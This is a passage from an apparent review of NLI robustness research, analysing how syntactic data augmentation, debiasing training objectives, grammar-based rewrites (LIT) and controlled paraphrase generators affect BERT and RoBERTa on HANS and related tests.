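### The cost on entailed pairs

A model can also raise its accuracy on non-entailed pairs by answering "not entailed" more often. Accuracy on the entailed overlap pairs fell from 0.96 to 0.77, so some of this happened here. Averaging the accuracy on both labels better measures how well the model tells them apart. The averages below are calculated from Min and colleagues' figures for 1,215 inverted pairs.

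| HANS pairs | Not entailed | Entailed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 0.41 → 0.89 | 1.00 → 0.86 | 0.71 → 0.88 |
| Relative clauses | 0.33 → 0.83 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.66 → 0.86 |
| Conjunctions | 0.45 → 0.81 | 0.83 → 0.66 | 0.64 → 0.74 |
| Passives | 0.01 → 0.13 | 1.00 → 0.67 | 0.51 → 0.40 |
| All overlap pairs | 0.28 → 0.73 | 0.96 → 0.77 | 0.62 → 0.75 |
| Subsequence pairs | 0.05 → 0.23 | 0.99 → 0.85 | 0.52 → 0.54 |
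| Constituent pairs | 0.13 → 0.18 | 0.99 → 0.97 | 0.56 → 0.58 |

(The first four rows are kinds of overlap pair.)

The averages are rough, since the entailed and non-entailed sentences for a construction aren't exact mirror images, but they show that the gains on prepositional phrases and relative clauses are mostly genuine. The improvement on subsequence pairs comes largely from the model answering "not entailed" more often. Most of it is on one type of non-entailed pair, such as *The managers heard the secretary resigned* and *The managers heard the secretary*, where accuracy rose from 0.02 to 0.50. Accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.71 on entailed pairs such as *The artists avoided the actors that performed* and *The artists avoided the actors*. In both types, the hypothesis is the premise with its ending cut off.

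Accuracy on all of HANS rose only from 0.57 to 0.62. The set of 405 inverted pairs reached 0.63, and the combined set of 405 reached 0.65. Min and colleagues call inversion alone more effective than the combination, which is true for the non-entailed overlap pairs. However, the combined set kept accuracy on the entailed ones at 0.92, perhaps because some of its passive examples reverse the order of the nouns without changing the meaning.

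After training on 1,215 inverted pairs, the model did worse on passives overall. It answered "not entailed" for 33% of the entailed passives but for only 13% of the non-entailed ones. The order of the nouns may explain this. *The authors were supported by the tourists* entails *The tourists supported the authors*, where the nouns are reversed. *The senators were helped by the managers* doesn't entail *The senators helped the managers*, where the nouns keep their order. In the inverted training pairs, reversed order always goes with "not entailed", so a model that partly relied on noun order would make these errors. The model can't be relying on noun order alone, because the banker and the tourists appear in the same order in both sentences of the relative-clause example, and accuracy on that type rose to 0.83.

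Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyzes a similar trade-off with a simplified linear model. When one cue points to the right label and another to the wrong one, training that removes the model's reliance on the helpful cue can turn a correct prediction into an error, because the misleading cue then decides the answer. This may happen with entailed passives, where word overlap would be the helpful cue and reversed noun order the misleading one. But Alavi's analysis concerns edits that preserve the label, so it applies to inversion only by analogy.

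### What the results say about the two hypotheses

Min and colleagues conclude that the Missed Connection Hypothesis is right for most of the overlap constructions. About 400 examples of one construction were enough to improve several others, which would be surprising if BERT had to learn each from scratch. They think the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis may be right for passives. Non-entailed passives reached 0.29 with 405 inverted pairs and dropped to 0.13 with 1,215. If pretraining left BERT with a poor representation of passives, it would need many more examples, which fits McCoy and colleagues' result that BERT could handle HANS passives after training on 30,000 HANS-like examples.

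The evidence on passives also fits a simpler explanation. Inverted pairs contain no passives, and they teach the model that exchanging the nouns around an active verb changes the meaning. BERT would get passives wrong by applying the same rule to them, even if it represents them perfectly well. Training on 1,215 of Min and colleagues' own passive examples doesn't settle the question, because accuracy on the non-entailed HANS passives remained at 0.01.

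The small gains on the other two heuristics also have more than one possible cause. In a subsequence pair, the hypothesis keeps the premise's word order, so a model cannot detect the error by checking for swapped nouns. Min and colleagues suggest that the model treats unbroken subsequences separately from other overlap and that further improvement may require training examples with such subsequences.

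### Why inversion worked better than passivization

Min and colleagues conjecture that passivization may have had weak results because the model learned to use word order only in sentences with visible passive markers such as *by*. If so, accuracy on the HANS passives should have improved, since they also contain *by*, but it did not. The passive sentence is the hypothesis in the training pairs but the premise in HANS, and what the model learned for one position may not have transferred to the other.

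A passive hypothesis also contains words its active premise lacks, such as *is* and *by*, so the pair doesn't have full word overlap and isn't strictly a counterexample to the cue. An inverted hypothesis, by contrast, has the same words as its premise, except where the verb changes to agree with the new subject.

The labels explain less of the gap between passivization and inversion. Passivization with the transformed hypothesis produces some entailed pairs, which don't weaken the link between overlap and entailment. But even using only the non-entailed passives gave 0.45 at best, compared with 0.73 for inversion.

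The advantage of inversion also depends on the premise. With the original MNLI premise and 1,215 examples, passivization scored 0.54 and inversion 0.44. Each score is an average of only five runs, and Min and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

### Wrong labels and unnatural sentences

Inversion does not always change what follows from a sentence, as in the earlier example of the buyer who met the seller. Other verbs that describe a mutual relation, such as *marry* or *resemble*, cause the same problem. Min and colleagues accepted the resulting wrong labels and did not estimate how common they are. They note that the errors did not hurt accuracy on MNLI, but this is weak evidence that the errors are harmless, because MNLI accuracy barely depends on pairs that differ only in who does what to whom.

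The procedure also produces odd sentences, such as turning *The carriage made a lot of noise* into *A lot of noise made the carriage*. A model could learn to reject a hypothesis because it is absurd, without comparing its structure to that of the premise. But that can't explain the perfect score on subject-object swaps in HANS, because those sentences are plausible in both directions. The oddness may even have helped somewhat, because an absurd inverted sentence is unlikely to follow from the original, which makes its label more likely to be correct.

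### Changing the training objective instead

Other researchers left the training examples unchanged and adjusted how much the model learns from each. These methods begin with a bias-only model, which can use only the suspected cue. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, gave theirs a few features of each MNLI pair, including whether the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and how similar the words of the two sentences are.

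A product of experts multiplies the probabilities from the bias-only model and the main model during training, and then uses the main model alone for testing. If *b* stands for the bias-only model's probabilities and *p* for the main model's, the combined prediction is

*p̂* = softmax(log *p* + log *b*)

Suppose there are two labels, and the bias-only model gives entailment a probability of 0.9 because of high overlap, while the main model gives it 0.5. The combined probability of entailment is then 0.9. If the pair is an entailment, the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.11, so learning the cue in the main model as well would reduce the loss very little. If the pair is not an entailment, the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.30. The adjustment to the main model's score for the correct label is proportional to 1 minus the combined probability of that label, so it is nine times larger when the pair is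 not an entailment.

Learned-mixin, which Clark and colleagues introduced, lets the main model decide for each example how far to trust the bias-only model. It multiplies log *b* by a learned weight *g*(*x*):

*p̂* = softmax(log *p* + *g*(*x*) log *b*)

Training can set this weight to zero, and the main model can then learn the cue again. A variant, learned-mixin+H, prevents this by penalising uncertain predictions from the bias-only part. Clark and colleagues also tried simple reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each example by one minus the probability the bias-only model gives the correct label.

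Two other papers introduced closely related methods. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) trained the two parts of a product of experts together. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) trained the bias-only model first, then fitted the main model to what the bias-only model left unexplained. With the usual loss function, this also amounts to multiplying the two models' probabilities.

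Min and colleagues compare their results with these methods in a table, but two of its rows need correction. The row for learned-mixin+H contains the figures for Clark and colleagues' reweighting. A later comparison, *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022), labels the two correctly, with overall HANS scores of 66.15 for learned-mixin+H and 69.19 for reweighting. The row for He and colleagues' method contains F1 scores, which combine how many of a label's examples a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that label. HANS has equal numbers of both labels for each heuristic, so these F1 scores can be converted to approximate accuracies. The table below uses the corrected figures.

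| Method | HANS overall | Entailed overlap | Non-entailed overlap | Non-entailed subsequence | Non-entailed constituent | MNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, 405 pairs (Min and colleagues) | 0.57 → 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 84 → 84 |
| Combined, 405 pairs (Min and colleagues) | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 84 → 84 |
| Reweighting (Clark and colleagues) | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 84.2 → 83.5 |
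| Product of experts (Clark and colleagues) | 0.62 → 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 84.2 → 83.0 |
| Learned-mixin+H (Clark and colleagues) | 0.62 → 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 84.2 → 84.0 |
| Product of experts (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | 0.62 → 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 84.5 → 84.2 |
| Residual fitting (He and colleagues) | 0.52 → 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 84.5 → 81.7 |

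All seven rows use the same version of BERT, but the HANS scores before any intervention range from 0.52 to 0.62. Differences of a few points between the methods therefore mean little. Min and colleagues also caution against a direct comparison, because they wanted to find out how the training examples affect BERT and kept the model and training procedure the same.

Several of the training-objective methods did much better than inversion on the subsequence and constituent pairs. Their bias-only models include features for these heuristics (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' model even has one for constituents), whereas inversion provides counterexamples only to general word overlap. For reweighting and Clark and colleagues' product of experts, these gains came with more errors on entailed pairs. Learned-mixin+H, which changes the loss, and the combined augmentation set, which adds 405 examples,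 have nearly identical profiles across the columns.

The result for learned-mixin+H is probably somewhat optimistic. Clark and colleagues had no separate data for choosing the strength of its penalty, so they used HANS itself, which they acknowledge is an important caveat. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that such tuning raised the HANS score of one of their methods, which weights examples much as reweighting does, from 69.3% with a default setting to 72.0% with the best of five settings.

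Training a bias-only model doesn't always require knowing the cue in advance. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) describes a product of experts in which the bias-only part is a very small language model, which tends to pick up the easiest patterns. With this method, BERT's accuracy was 0.75 on non-entailed overlap pairs and 0.72 on entailed ones, close to the figures for inversion. But its accuracy on the mismatched part of MNLI fell from 84.9% to 81.2%.

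Changing the loss can only give more weight to counterexamples already in the training data, and MNLI has just 261 for full word overlap. He et al. consider the extreme case, in which the cue correctly predicts the label of every training example. The bias-only model then predicts every label, so the main model learns nothing, and the only remedy is to collect more data or add altered examples. Augmentation supplies the missing counterexamples, but someone has to write a rule for each kind.

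Methods aimed at one cue may also affect others. In *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures*, Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues (2020) found that a product of experts aimed at word overlap lowered BERT's accuracy from 75.3% to 73.2% on the "hard" MNLI examples, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. In Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on a similar set stayed about the same (77.6% before, 77.9% after). In the same experiments, a product of experts aimed only at cues in the hypothesis did not help on HANS, while one aimed at both kinds of cue improved accuracy on both HANS and the hard set. Min and colleagues tested their models only on MNLI and HANS, so their results don't show whether inversion affects hypothesis-only cues.

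### Other models and tasks

Min and colleagues worked only with BERT and only in English. Moosavi and colleagues tested BERT and two other pretrained models, XLNet and RoBERTa, with a different kind of augmentation. They kept the number of training examples the same and ended each sentence with a list of its verbs and who does what to whom. For *Someone takes the drink, then holds it*, the list shows that "someone" takes "the drink" and that "someone" holds "it". They added these lists only to the training sentences, not to the test sentences.

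This augmentation raised BERT's average accuracy on the HANS overlap pairs (entailed and non-entailed together) from 62.9% to 69.8%, while RoBERTa's fell slightly, from 83.3% to 82.1%. Even without augmentation, RoBERTa scored higher than the 75% that BERT reached with Min and colleagues' inverted pairs. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but more pretraining, and both were fine-tuned on the same MNLI data. The shortage of counterexamples in MNLI therefore can't fully explain BERT's failure, and better pretraining can achieve some of what augmentation does.

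Moosavi and colleagues also tried subject-object swaps on SWAG, a dataset in which a model reads a description of a situation and chooses the most plausible continuation. They replaced one of the wrong continuations with an inverted copy of the description, such as *A key holds up someone* after *Someone holds up a key*. The models often chose the absurd copy:

| Accuracy (%) | SWAG, ordinary training | SWAG, with added lists | Swap test, ordinary training | Swap test, with added lists |
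|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 81.1 | 79.1 | 27.7 | 47.1 |
| XLNet | 80.2 | 77.8 | 37.0 | 63.3 |
| RoBERTa | 83.7 | 82.0 | 49.1 | 60.9 |

This happened although word overlap is not a useful cue in SWAG. A classifier that uses only overlap scores 26% there, about the same as guessing, compared with 65% on MNLI. Models can therefore develop a preference for repeated words even when overlap is not linked to the correct answer in the fine-tuning data, and balancing that data might not remove the preference. The added lists helped all three models on the swap test but lowered their scores on ordinary SWAG questions by about two points.

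Giving a model a sentence's structure does not guarantee that the model will use it. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) describes NLI models trained on graphs of each sentence's meaning instead of its words. The graphs for *The judge and the president advised the scientist* and *The scientist advised the judge* share most of their elements, so a model could learn to count shared elements just as it counts shared words. This is only a conjecture, and the paper's account of the models' errors on HANS is inconsistent about which label the models prefer.

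A more recent paper, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), looks for the missed connection inside a model. It identifies the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that help Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, process constructions such as *the banker who the tourists saw*, where the model has to link *the banker* to *saw* even though it isn't in the usual position of an object. Given HANS questions in a prompt with a few examples, and without fine-tuning on MNLI, the model had an accuracy of 52.3%, barely better than guessing. Multiplying the output of those heads by 1.5 raised accuracy to 54.9%, while multiplying it by 0.8 lowered it to 51.6%. The direction of these changes fits the Missed Connection Hypothesis, since the model already had the syntactic components and did better when they had more influence. But the gain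 was small, and most of the model's errors remained.

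## Rewriting sentences with a hand-written grammar

Min and colleagues rearranged phrases in a parse and needed a separate procedure for each construction. The system in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2020) instead edits a formal representation of the sentence's meaning and uses a grammar of English to generate the wording.

The English Resource Grammar (ERG) is a large set of explicit rules and word types that linguists write by hand. By 2020 they had worked on it for more than twenty years, and they are still developing it. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) explains that the grammar is meant to provide a structure for every well-formed English sentence and reject all other strings. A program called ACE uses the grammar to convert a sentence into a representation of its meaning and to generate sentences from such a representation.

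### From a sentence to its meaning and back

LIT has four steps:

1. ACE parses the sentence into a meaning representation.
2. A rule alters the representation.
3. ACE generates the sentences that the grammar allows for the altered representation.
4. The language model GPT-2 ranks these sentences, and LIT keeps the best one.

The representation of *Alice saw Bob* is a list of entries. One entry gives *x3* the name Alice, and another gives *x9* the name Bob. The entry for seeing has *x3* as its first argument (the one who sees) and *x9* as its second (the one seen). It also introduces an event, *e2*, with the feature "past tense". A pointer marks the entry for seeing as the top entry, the one that the whole sentence asserts.

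The it-cleft rule adds an entry for a special verb *be*, whose first argument is Alice and whose second is the seeing. It has its own event, *e15*, in the present tense. The rule then moves the top pointer from the seeing to the new entry and makes *e15* the main event of the sentence. The result corresponds to *It is Alice who saw Bob*. The entry for seeing still has Alice first and Bob second, so the rewrite preserves who saw whom. A rule that swaps subject and object only has to exchange *x3* and *x9* in that entry.

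The third step also removes some mistakes. If a combination of rules produces a representation for *Alice may will see Bob*, ACE generates nothing, because the grammar doesn't accept that string. When it accepts several sentences, GPT-2 compares their perplexity, which for a sentence of *N* words is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(word | preceding words))

Perplexity is low when the model assigns each word a high probability given the words before it, so the sentence with the lowest perplexity is usually the most natural.

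LIT has rules for seven kinds of rewrite. Applied to *Alice saw Bob*, they would give sentences like these:

| Rewrite | Result |
|---|---|
| Yes/no question | Did Alice see Bob? |
| It-cleft | It is Alice who saw Bob. |
| Tense and aspect | Alice will see Bob. |
| Modality | Alice may see Bob. |
| Negation | Alice didn't see Bob. |
| Passive | Bob was seen by Alice. |
| Subject-object swap | Bob saw Alice. |

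LIT can also apply a second rule to the result of the first, as in *Rock will be drilled by a woman*, which is both future and passive.

The grammar produces some sentences that are well formed but strange, such as *It is a board game that is playing a woman* and *A bike is being ridden by no woman*. Li and colleagues had three graduate students judge whether 50 sentences from each of eleven kinds of rewrite were grammatical. The share that the majority accepted ranged from 82% for past-tense passives to 100% for several kinds, including sentences with "may".

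### Rules for the new labels

LIT rewrites single sentences and does not determine how a rewrite affects the relation between a premise and a hypothesis, so Li and colleagues wrote separate rules for the labels. The invented examples below all start from the contradiction *Bob is washing a car* and *Bob is reading a book*.

| Change to the premise | Change to the hypothesis | New label | Example |
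|---|---|---|---|
| It-cleft | It-cleft | Unchanged | It is Bob who is washing a car. / It is Bob who is reading a book. |
| Passive | Passive | Unchanged | A car is being washed by Bob. / A book is being read by Bob. |
| "May" added | None | Neutral | Bob may be washing a car. / Bob is reading a book. |
| Future | Past | Neutral | Bob will be washing a car. / Bob was reading a book. |
| Past | Future | Neutral | Bob was washing a car. / Bob will be reading a book. |

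(The paper's running text describes the two tense conditions the other way round. The order in the table follows the paper's own printed examples.)

The third rule is based on the idea that a premise with "may" leaves open whether the event is happening, so it can neither establish nor rule out the hypothesis. The tense rules are based on the idea that events at different times usually don't affect each other, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that *Alice died* contradicts *Alice will be eating*. The "may" rule has exceptions too. *The man in the red hat may be singing* still entails *The man has a hat*, because only the singing is uncertain.

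Three experts labelled 100 randomly chosen rewritten pairs to estimate how often the rules go wrong. They agreed with 79% of the inferred labels overall, 92% for label-preserving rewrites and 76% for label-changing ones. Judging by these percentages, only about a fifth of the sample was label-preserving, so the 92% is based on roughly twenty pairs.

The experiments did not use questions, negation or subject-object swaps. They therefore test a different set of cues from Min and colleagues' inversion.

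### Which sentences the grammar can rewrite

LIT produced at least one rewrite of each sentence in 21.0% of MNLI pairs and 19.7% of SNLI pairs. Parsing failures explain only part of this low share. The grammar covered 82.6% of the sentences in a standard collection of *Wall Street Journal* text. If it covered the same share of MNLI sentences, both sentences would parse in about 68% of pairs, assuming success on one is independent of success on the other. Most of the remaining losses probably occur when no rule fits a sentence or ACE cannot turn the altered representation into words.

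Generation fails fairly often even when the meaning representation is unaltered. Dan (2026), in *Scoring Both Directions*, gave ACE about 9,900 correct meaning representations from the grammar's own collection of parsed sentences, and ACE generated a sentence for 79% of them. Parsing has improved, however, so LIT would probably reach more pairs with a current release. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) cites the grammar's 2025 documentation, which puts its coverage at 94% of reasonably well-edited English text.

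Low coverage can also bias the added examples. Li and colleagues note that the grammar is more likely to fail on complicated sentences. In their tests, RoBERTa-large scored between 90.9% and 95.3% on the original versions of the pairs that LIT could rewrite, compared with 90.0% on the whole matched part of MNLI, which suggests that the rewritable pairs are somewhat easier.

### Results with RoBERTa

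Li and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of BERT and two of RoBERTa, first on the original data and then on the original data plus all five kinds of rewritten pair. The rewritten pairs added about 35,000 examples, or 9%, to MNLI, far more than the 405 inverted pairs in Min and colleagues' experiment. The next table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa-large.

| Premise / hypothesis | Correct label | Pairs added to training | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
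|---|---|---|---|---|
| "May" / unchanged | Neutral | 13,000 | 15.1 | 99.1 |
| Future / past | Neutral | 3,000 | 5.4 | 99.1 |
| Past / future | Neutral | 3,000 | 42.0 | 99.6 |
| It-cleft / it-cleft | As in MNLI | 13,000 | 85.2 | 89.8 |
| Passive / passive | As in MNLI | 3,000 | 91.0 | 91.9 |
| MNLI, matched | | | 90.0 | 90.1 |
| MNLI, mismatched | | | 90.3 | 89.8 |

All models used the same random seed, so each figure probably comes from a single training run. That matters little for a rise from 15% to 99%, but the change for passives is only about two of the 236 test pairs and may be due to chance.

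Without augmentation, all four models did about equally badly on "may", with accuracies between 13.1% and 15.1%, although RoBERTa's additional pretraining had made a large difference on HANS. One possible reason is that MNLI contains hardly any such examples. Among the sentences that LIT could analyze, 0.58% had "may", and Li and colleagues apparently found no pairs that combined past and future. It-clefts were even rarer, at 0.23%, but a model can ignore the cleft and still get the label right.

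The high scores on clefts and passives before augmentation are therefore weak evidence that the models understood these constructions. The rewrites keep the words that go with each label, such as "sleeping" with contradiction, so models can still use these cues to predict the label. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) makes a similar argument about cruder changes, such as removing all nouns or shuffling the words. Models keep much of their accuracy on familiar NLI benchmarks after such changes, and the paper attributes this to shortcuts in the datasets, some of them carried by function words (grammatical words such as "not" or "will").

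The "may" rewrites should weaken these older cues a little, because they keep the hypothesis and change the label. SNLI has 550,000 training pairs, and LIT adds 48,000 with "may" in the premise, all labelled neutral. If "sleeping" appears in the added hypotheses at the same rate as in SNLI, the share of "sleeping" hypotheses that are contradictions falls from 0.88 to about 0.81. Li and colleagues did not test whether a hypothesis-only classifier does worse on the augmented data.

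### "May" as a new cue

Li and colleagues first interpret the improvement as a better understanding of "may" and tense. They then concede that the models may have memorized the "trick" of associating "may" and a change of tense with the label "neutral". The same rules generate the training and test pairs, and every correct answer in the three label-changing test sets is "neutral". A model that answered "neutral" whenever the premise contained "may" would get a perfect score on the "may" set without comparing the two sentences.

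The experts agreed with only 76% of the rule's labels for the label-changing pairs, so a model that judged the pairs as they did would score about 76%. The original scores of 15.1% and 5.4% are far below that, so wrong labels can't account for the failure. The trained model scores 99.1%, far above 76%, so it reproduces the rule's labels even where people would probably disagree with them.

The size of the new cue can be estimated from the published counts. If 0.58% of the 392,000 MNLI premises contain "may", that is about 2,300 premises, and roughly a third of these pairs should be neutral. After LIT adds 13,000 neutral pairs, the neutral share is about

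(760 + 13,000) / (2,300 + 13,000) = 0.90

Even if none of the original pairs were neutral, the share would be 0.85. In the augmented data, "may" in the premise is therefore about as strong a cue for neutral as full word overlap is for entailment in ordinary MNLI (0.89).

Tense is less simple. About 3% of the sentences in MNLI that LIT could analyze are in the future tense. If the share is similar among premises, adding 3,000 neutral pairs raises the proportion of future-tense premises labeled neutral to only about 0.47. But every added pair with a future premise and a past hypothesis is neutral, and MNLI seems to have no other examples of this combination. The model must at least have used information from both sentences to get these pairs right, unless it picked up on some other trace of the rewriting.

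The nearly unchanged MNLI scores can't show whether the model has adopted the "may" cue. Only 0.58% of the pairs have a premise with "may". If the model answered "neutral" for all of them, it would be wrong on about two thirds, which would lower overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

A better test would include pairs with "may" that have different correct answers. For example, *Alice may be playing the piano* entails *Alice may be playing an instrument*. The same approach works for tense, since putting both sentences in the future usually keeps the label. LIT already has the rules for such pairs, and adding them to the training set would also weaken the new cues. Li and colleagues left for future work both the use of "may" in the hypothesis and whether their models rely on the trick.

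Varying the correct answers is also important in tests of newer models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports on 29 language models that judged inferences with words such as "might" and "probably" without being shown any examples. Most models favored either "yes" or "no" regardless of the type of inference. If every question in a test set had the same correct answer, such a bias could look like perfect understanding or complete failure.

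### Combinations absent from training

Li and colleagues also tested the models on sentences that combine two rewrites, each of which appeared only on its own in the training set. One example pairs *It is Bob who will be washing a car* with *It is Bob who was reading a book*. A model that had only memorized how the rewritten training sentences look should fail on these combinations. The table shows accuracy on MNLI pairs with a future premise and a past hypothesis.

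| Model | Tense only (%) | Tense and passive (%) | Tense and it-cleft (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, original training data | 5.4 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| RoBERTa-large, augmented | 99.1 | 94.9 | 76.1 |
| RoBERTa-base, augmented | 99.1 | 94.9 | 83.0 |
| BERT-large, augmented | 100.0 | 96.6 | 59.5 |
| BERT-base, augmented | 99.6 | 89.8 | 46.7 |

RoBERTa-large improved from 32.8% to 98.4% for passives and from 34.4% to 87.5% for clefts when the premise was in the past tense and the hypothesis in the future tense. Li and colleagues conclude that the model learned something systematic about the rewrites.

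The results show that what the models learned isn't tied to one sentence form, but not whether the models understand tense or rely on a few words. The correct answer is still always "neutral", and the passive sentences still contain the words that mark the tense, such as "will be" in one and "was" in the other. A model could therefore do well by learning to answer "neutral" when these words appear in the two sentences. The passive figures also come from only 59 test pairs, and the one example the paper prints has both sentences in the future, which is probably a misprint.

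The lower scores on clefts suggest that the knowledge is less general than the passive results imply. A cleft also keeps the tense words, but it moves them into a relative clause, leaving *is* as the main verb of both sentences. Models that relied on the main verb's tense would therefore make mistakes. Another possible explanation is that the training data has 13,000 clefted pairs that keep their MNLI label but only 3,000 such passive pairs, so the models may have learned more firmly that clefts don't change the answer. In either case, a reader who understood both tense and clefts should not do so much worse when the two are combined.

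### Rule collections and language models

A hand-written grammar offers precise control over each sentence, but building one takes decades, and the ERG covers only English. For languages without such a grammar, Li and colleagues suggest using a parser and generator trained on data, although this could bring back the biases of trained models. Another option is to write many small, independent rules. *NL-Augmenter*, by Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, describes 117 transformations that researchers submitted as Python programs. They include a subject-object switch, a change of tense and the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, as well as spelling mistakes and emojis. Far more of the transformations change words than syntax.

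These programs apply to more text than LIT does. On MNLI premises, the 37 rule-based transformations with reported results changed 64% of the sentences on average. This isn't directly comparable to LIT's 21%, which counts only pairs in which both sentences were rewritten.

The collection controls meaning less strictly than LIT. Dhole and colleagues accept "quasi-paraphrases" instead of requiring strict equivalence, though reviewers rejected submissions that changed labels without tracking the changes. People tagged each transformation by its effect on meaning, such as "always preserved" or "possibly changed". The tag describes the whole program, so a user can't learn from it whether a particular rewritten premise still entails its hypothesis. LIT's label rules can also be wrong, but they give a specific label for each kind of change to a pair.

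The tags may be unreliable. Transformations tagged as always preserving meaning lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy on MNLI by an average of 11 points, compared with 5 points for those tagged as possibly changing it. Dhole and colleagues suggest that the annotations may be inconsistent, or that models depend on familiar wording more than on meaning. They used the transformations only to expose weaknesses and say further experiments are needed to show whether training on the transformed text helps.

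Language models can also write the new examples directly. In *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025), researchers instructed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, to change the hypotheses of 3,000 SNLI examples so that a different label became correct. This avoids the limits of a grammar, but the new labels are reliable only if the model followed its instructions, and the researchers checked just 10% of the examples by hand.

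Dan's experiments suggest that a language model could take over LIT's last step, generating the sentence. For the meaning representations from which ACE could generate a sentence, ACE's own first choice scored 61.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original sentence. The score rose to 71.3 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose among ACE's ten best candidates, and to 77.5 when Claude Opus 5 wrote the sentence itself. ACE was better at parsing, recovering the exact meaning representation for 50.5% of about 1,000 sentences, compared with 1.4% for Opus 5. This comparison favours ACE, because the correct answers were the grammar's own analyses, and many of Opus 5's errors concerned the exact names that the grammar gives to words. But LIT's rules depend on those names and on the links between them, so a system of this kind would still need the grammar for parsing.

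## Label-preserving paraphrases and parse-tree edits

LIT needs a hand-written rule for each kind of rewrite and can only rewrite sentences its grammar covers. A paraphrase generator is a neural network that learns from examples how to reword sentences, so it can attempt any sentence. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) presented SCPN, a generator that lets the user choose the structure of the new sentence.

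### Choosing the form of a paraphrase

SCPN takes a sentence and a target parse and produces a paraphrase with that structure. The target is a constituency parse without the words. For *She drove home.* it would be

(S(NP(PRP))(VP(VBD)(NP(NN)))(.))

where PRP stands for a pronoun, VBD for a past-tense verb and NN for a noun.

Training SCPN requires many pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different structures. Iyyer and colleagues used over 50 million pairs made by back-translation. A translation program turned the Czech half of a Czech-English text collection into English, producing a second English version of each sentence. A parser then supplied the structure of both versions. SCPN learns to produce the second version from the first version and the parse of the second. It generates one word at a time, combining the previous word with weighted averages over the source sentence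 and the target parse.

Few users would want to write out full parses, so SCPN also accepts a template, which is just the top two levels of a parse. A second network expands the template into a full parse. Here are four of the published outputs for *You seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes*:

| Template | Output |
|---|---|
| Subordinate clause, comma, noun phrase, verb phrase | When the time comes, you'll be a great thief. |
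| Quotation, noun phrase, verb phrase | "You seem to be a great burglar, when the time comes." you said. |
| Question with a modal verb | Can I get a good burglar when the time comes? |
| Noun phrase, preposition, two noun phrases, verb phrase | Look at the time the thief comes. |

Iyyer and colleagues mark only the last one as a failure, caused by an unsuitable template, but the question also changes the original's meaning. A filter removes outputs that have too little in common with the source sentence. Crowdworkers still judged 18% of a filtered sample not to be paraphrases at all, about the same share as for back-translation, which here means translating a sentence into Czech and back. SCPN gives more control over structure. About 52% of its outputs matched the requested template exactly, compared with 11% for back-translation, which tends to keep the input's structure.

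### Learning without paraphrase pairs

Huang and Chang (2021), in *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs*, trained a generator, SynPG, on single sentences. The training program splits each sentence *x* into an unordered collection of its words, *x̄*, and its parse, *p*. SynPG learns to rebuild the sentence from the two by minimizing

−Σ log P(*xᵢ* | *x̄*, *p*, *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)

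To get a paraphrase from SynPG, the user supplies the words of a sentence and a different parse. Training hides 40% of the words at random so that SynPG learns to add words it wasn't given.

SynPG works because it removes the word order from the input sentence. Huang and Chang also trained a network on the parse and the sentence in its normal order, and it learned to copy the sentence regardless of the parse. Its outputs matched the target template 33.5% of the time, compared with 33.6% for returning the input unchanged and 71.0% for SynPG.

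But word order also shows who does what to whom. Huang and Chang expected SynPG to infer the roles from what is plausible, which works for a person and an apple but not for a dog and a cat, since either animal could plausibly act on the other. In *Unsupervised Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Generation with Abstract Meaning Representations*, Huang, Iyer and colleagues (2022) asked SynPG for a passive version of *The dog chased the cat on the street* and got *The dog was chased by the cat on the street*. Min and colleagues made the same change on purpose and labelled the result as not entailed. Using SynPG's sentence as a paraphrase in NLI training would teach the model that the original does entail it.

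Huang and colleagues' own generator, AMRPG, replaces the unordered words with an Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a graph of the concepts in a sentence and the relations between them. *He described her as a genius* and *She was a genius, according to his description* have the same graph. An existing parser produces the graph, and AMRPG learns to rebuild the sentence from the graph and the constituency parse. Given the sentence about the dog and the cat, it wrote *The cat was chased by a dog in the street*, which keeps the roles but changes an article and a preposition. On the back-translated collection, AMRPG scored 39.1 BLEU (overlap with a reference paraphrase), compared with 32.2 for SynPG and 58.3 for SCPN, which had the advantage of training on paraphrase pairs.

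### Stability under rewording

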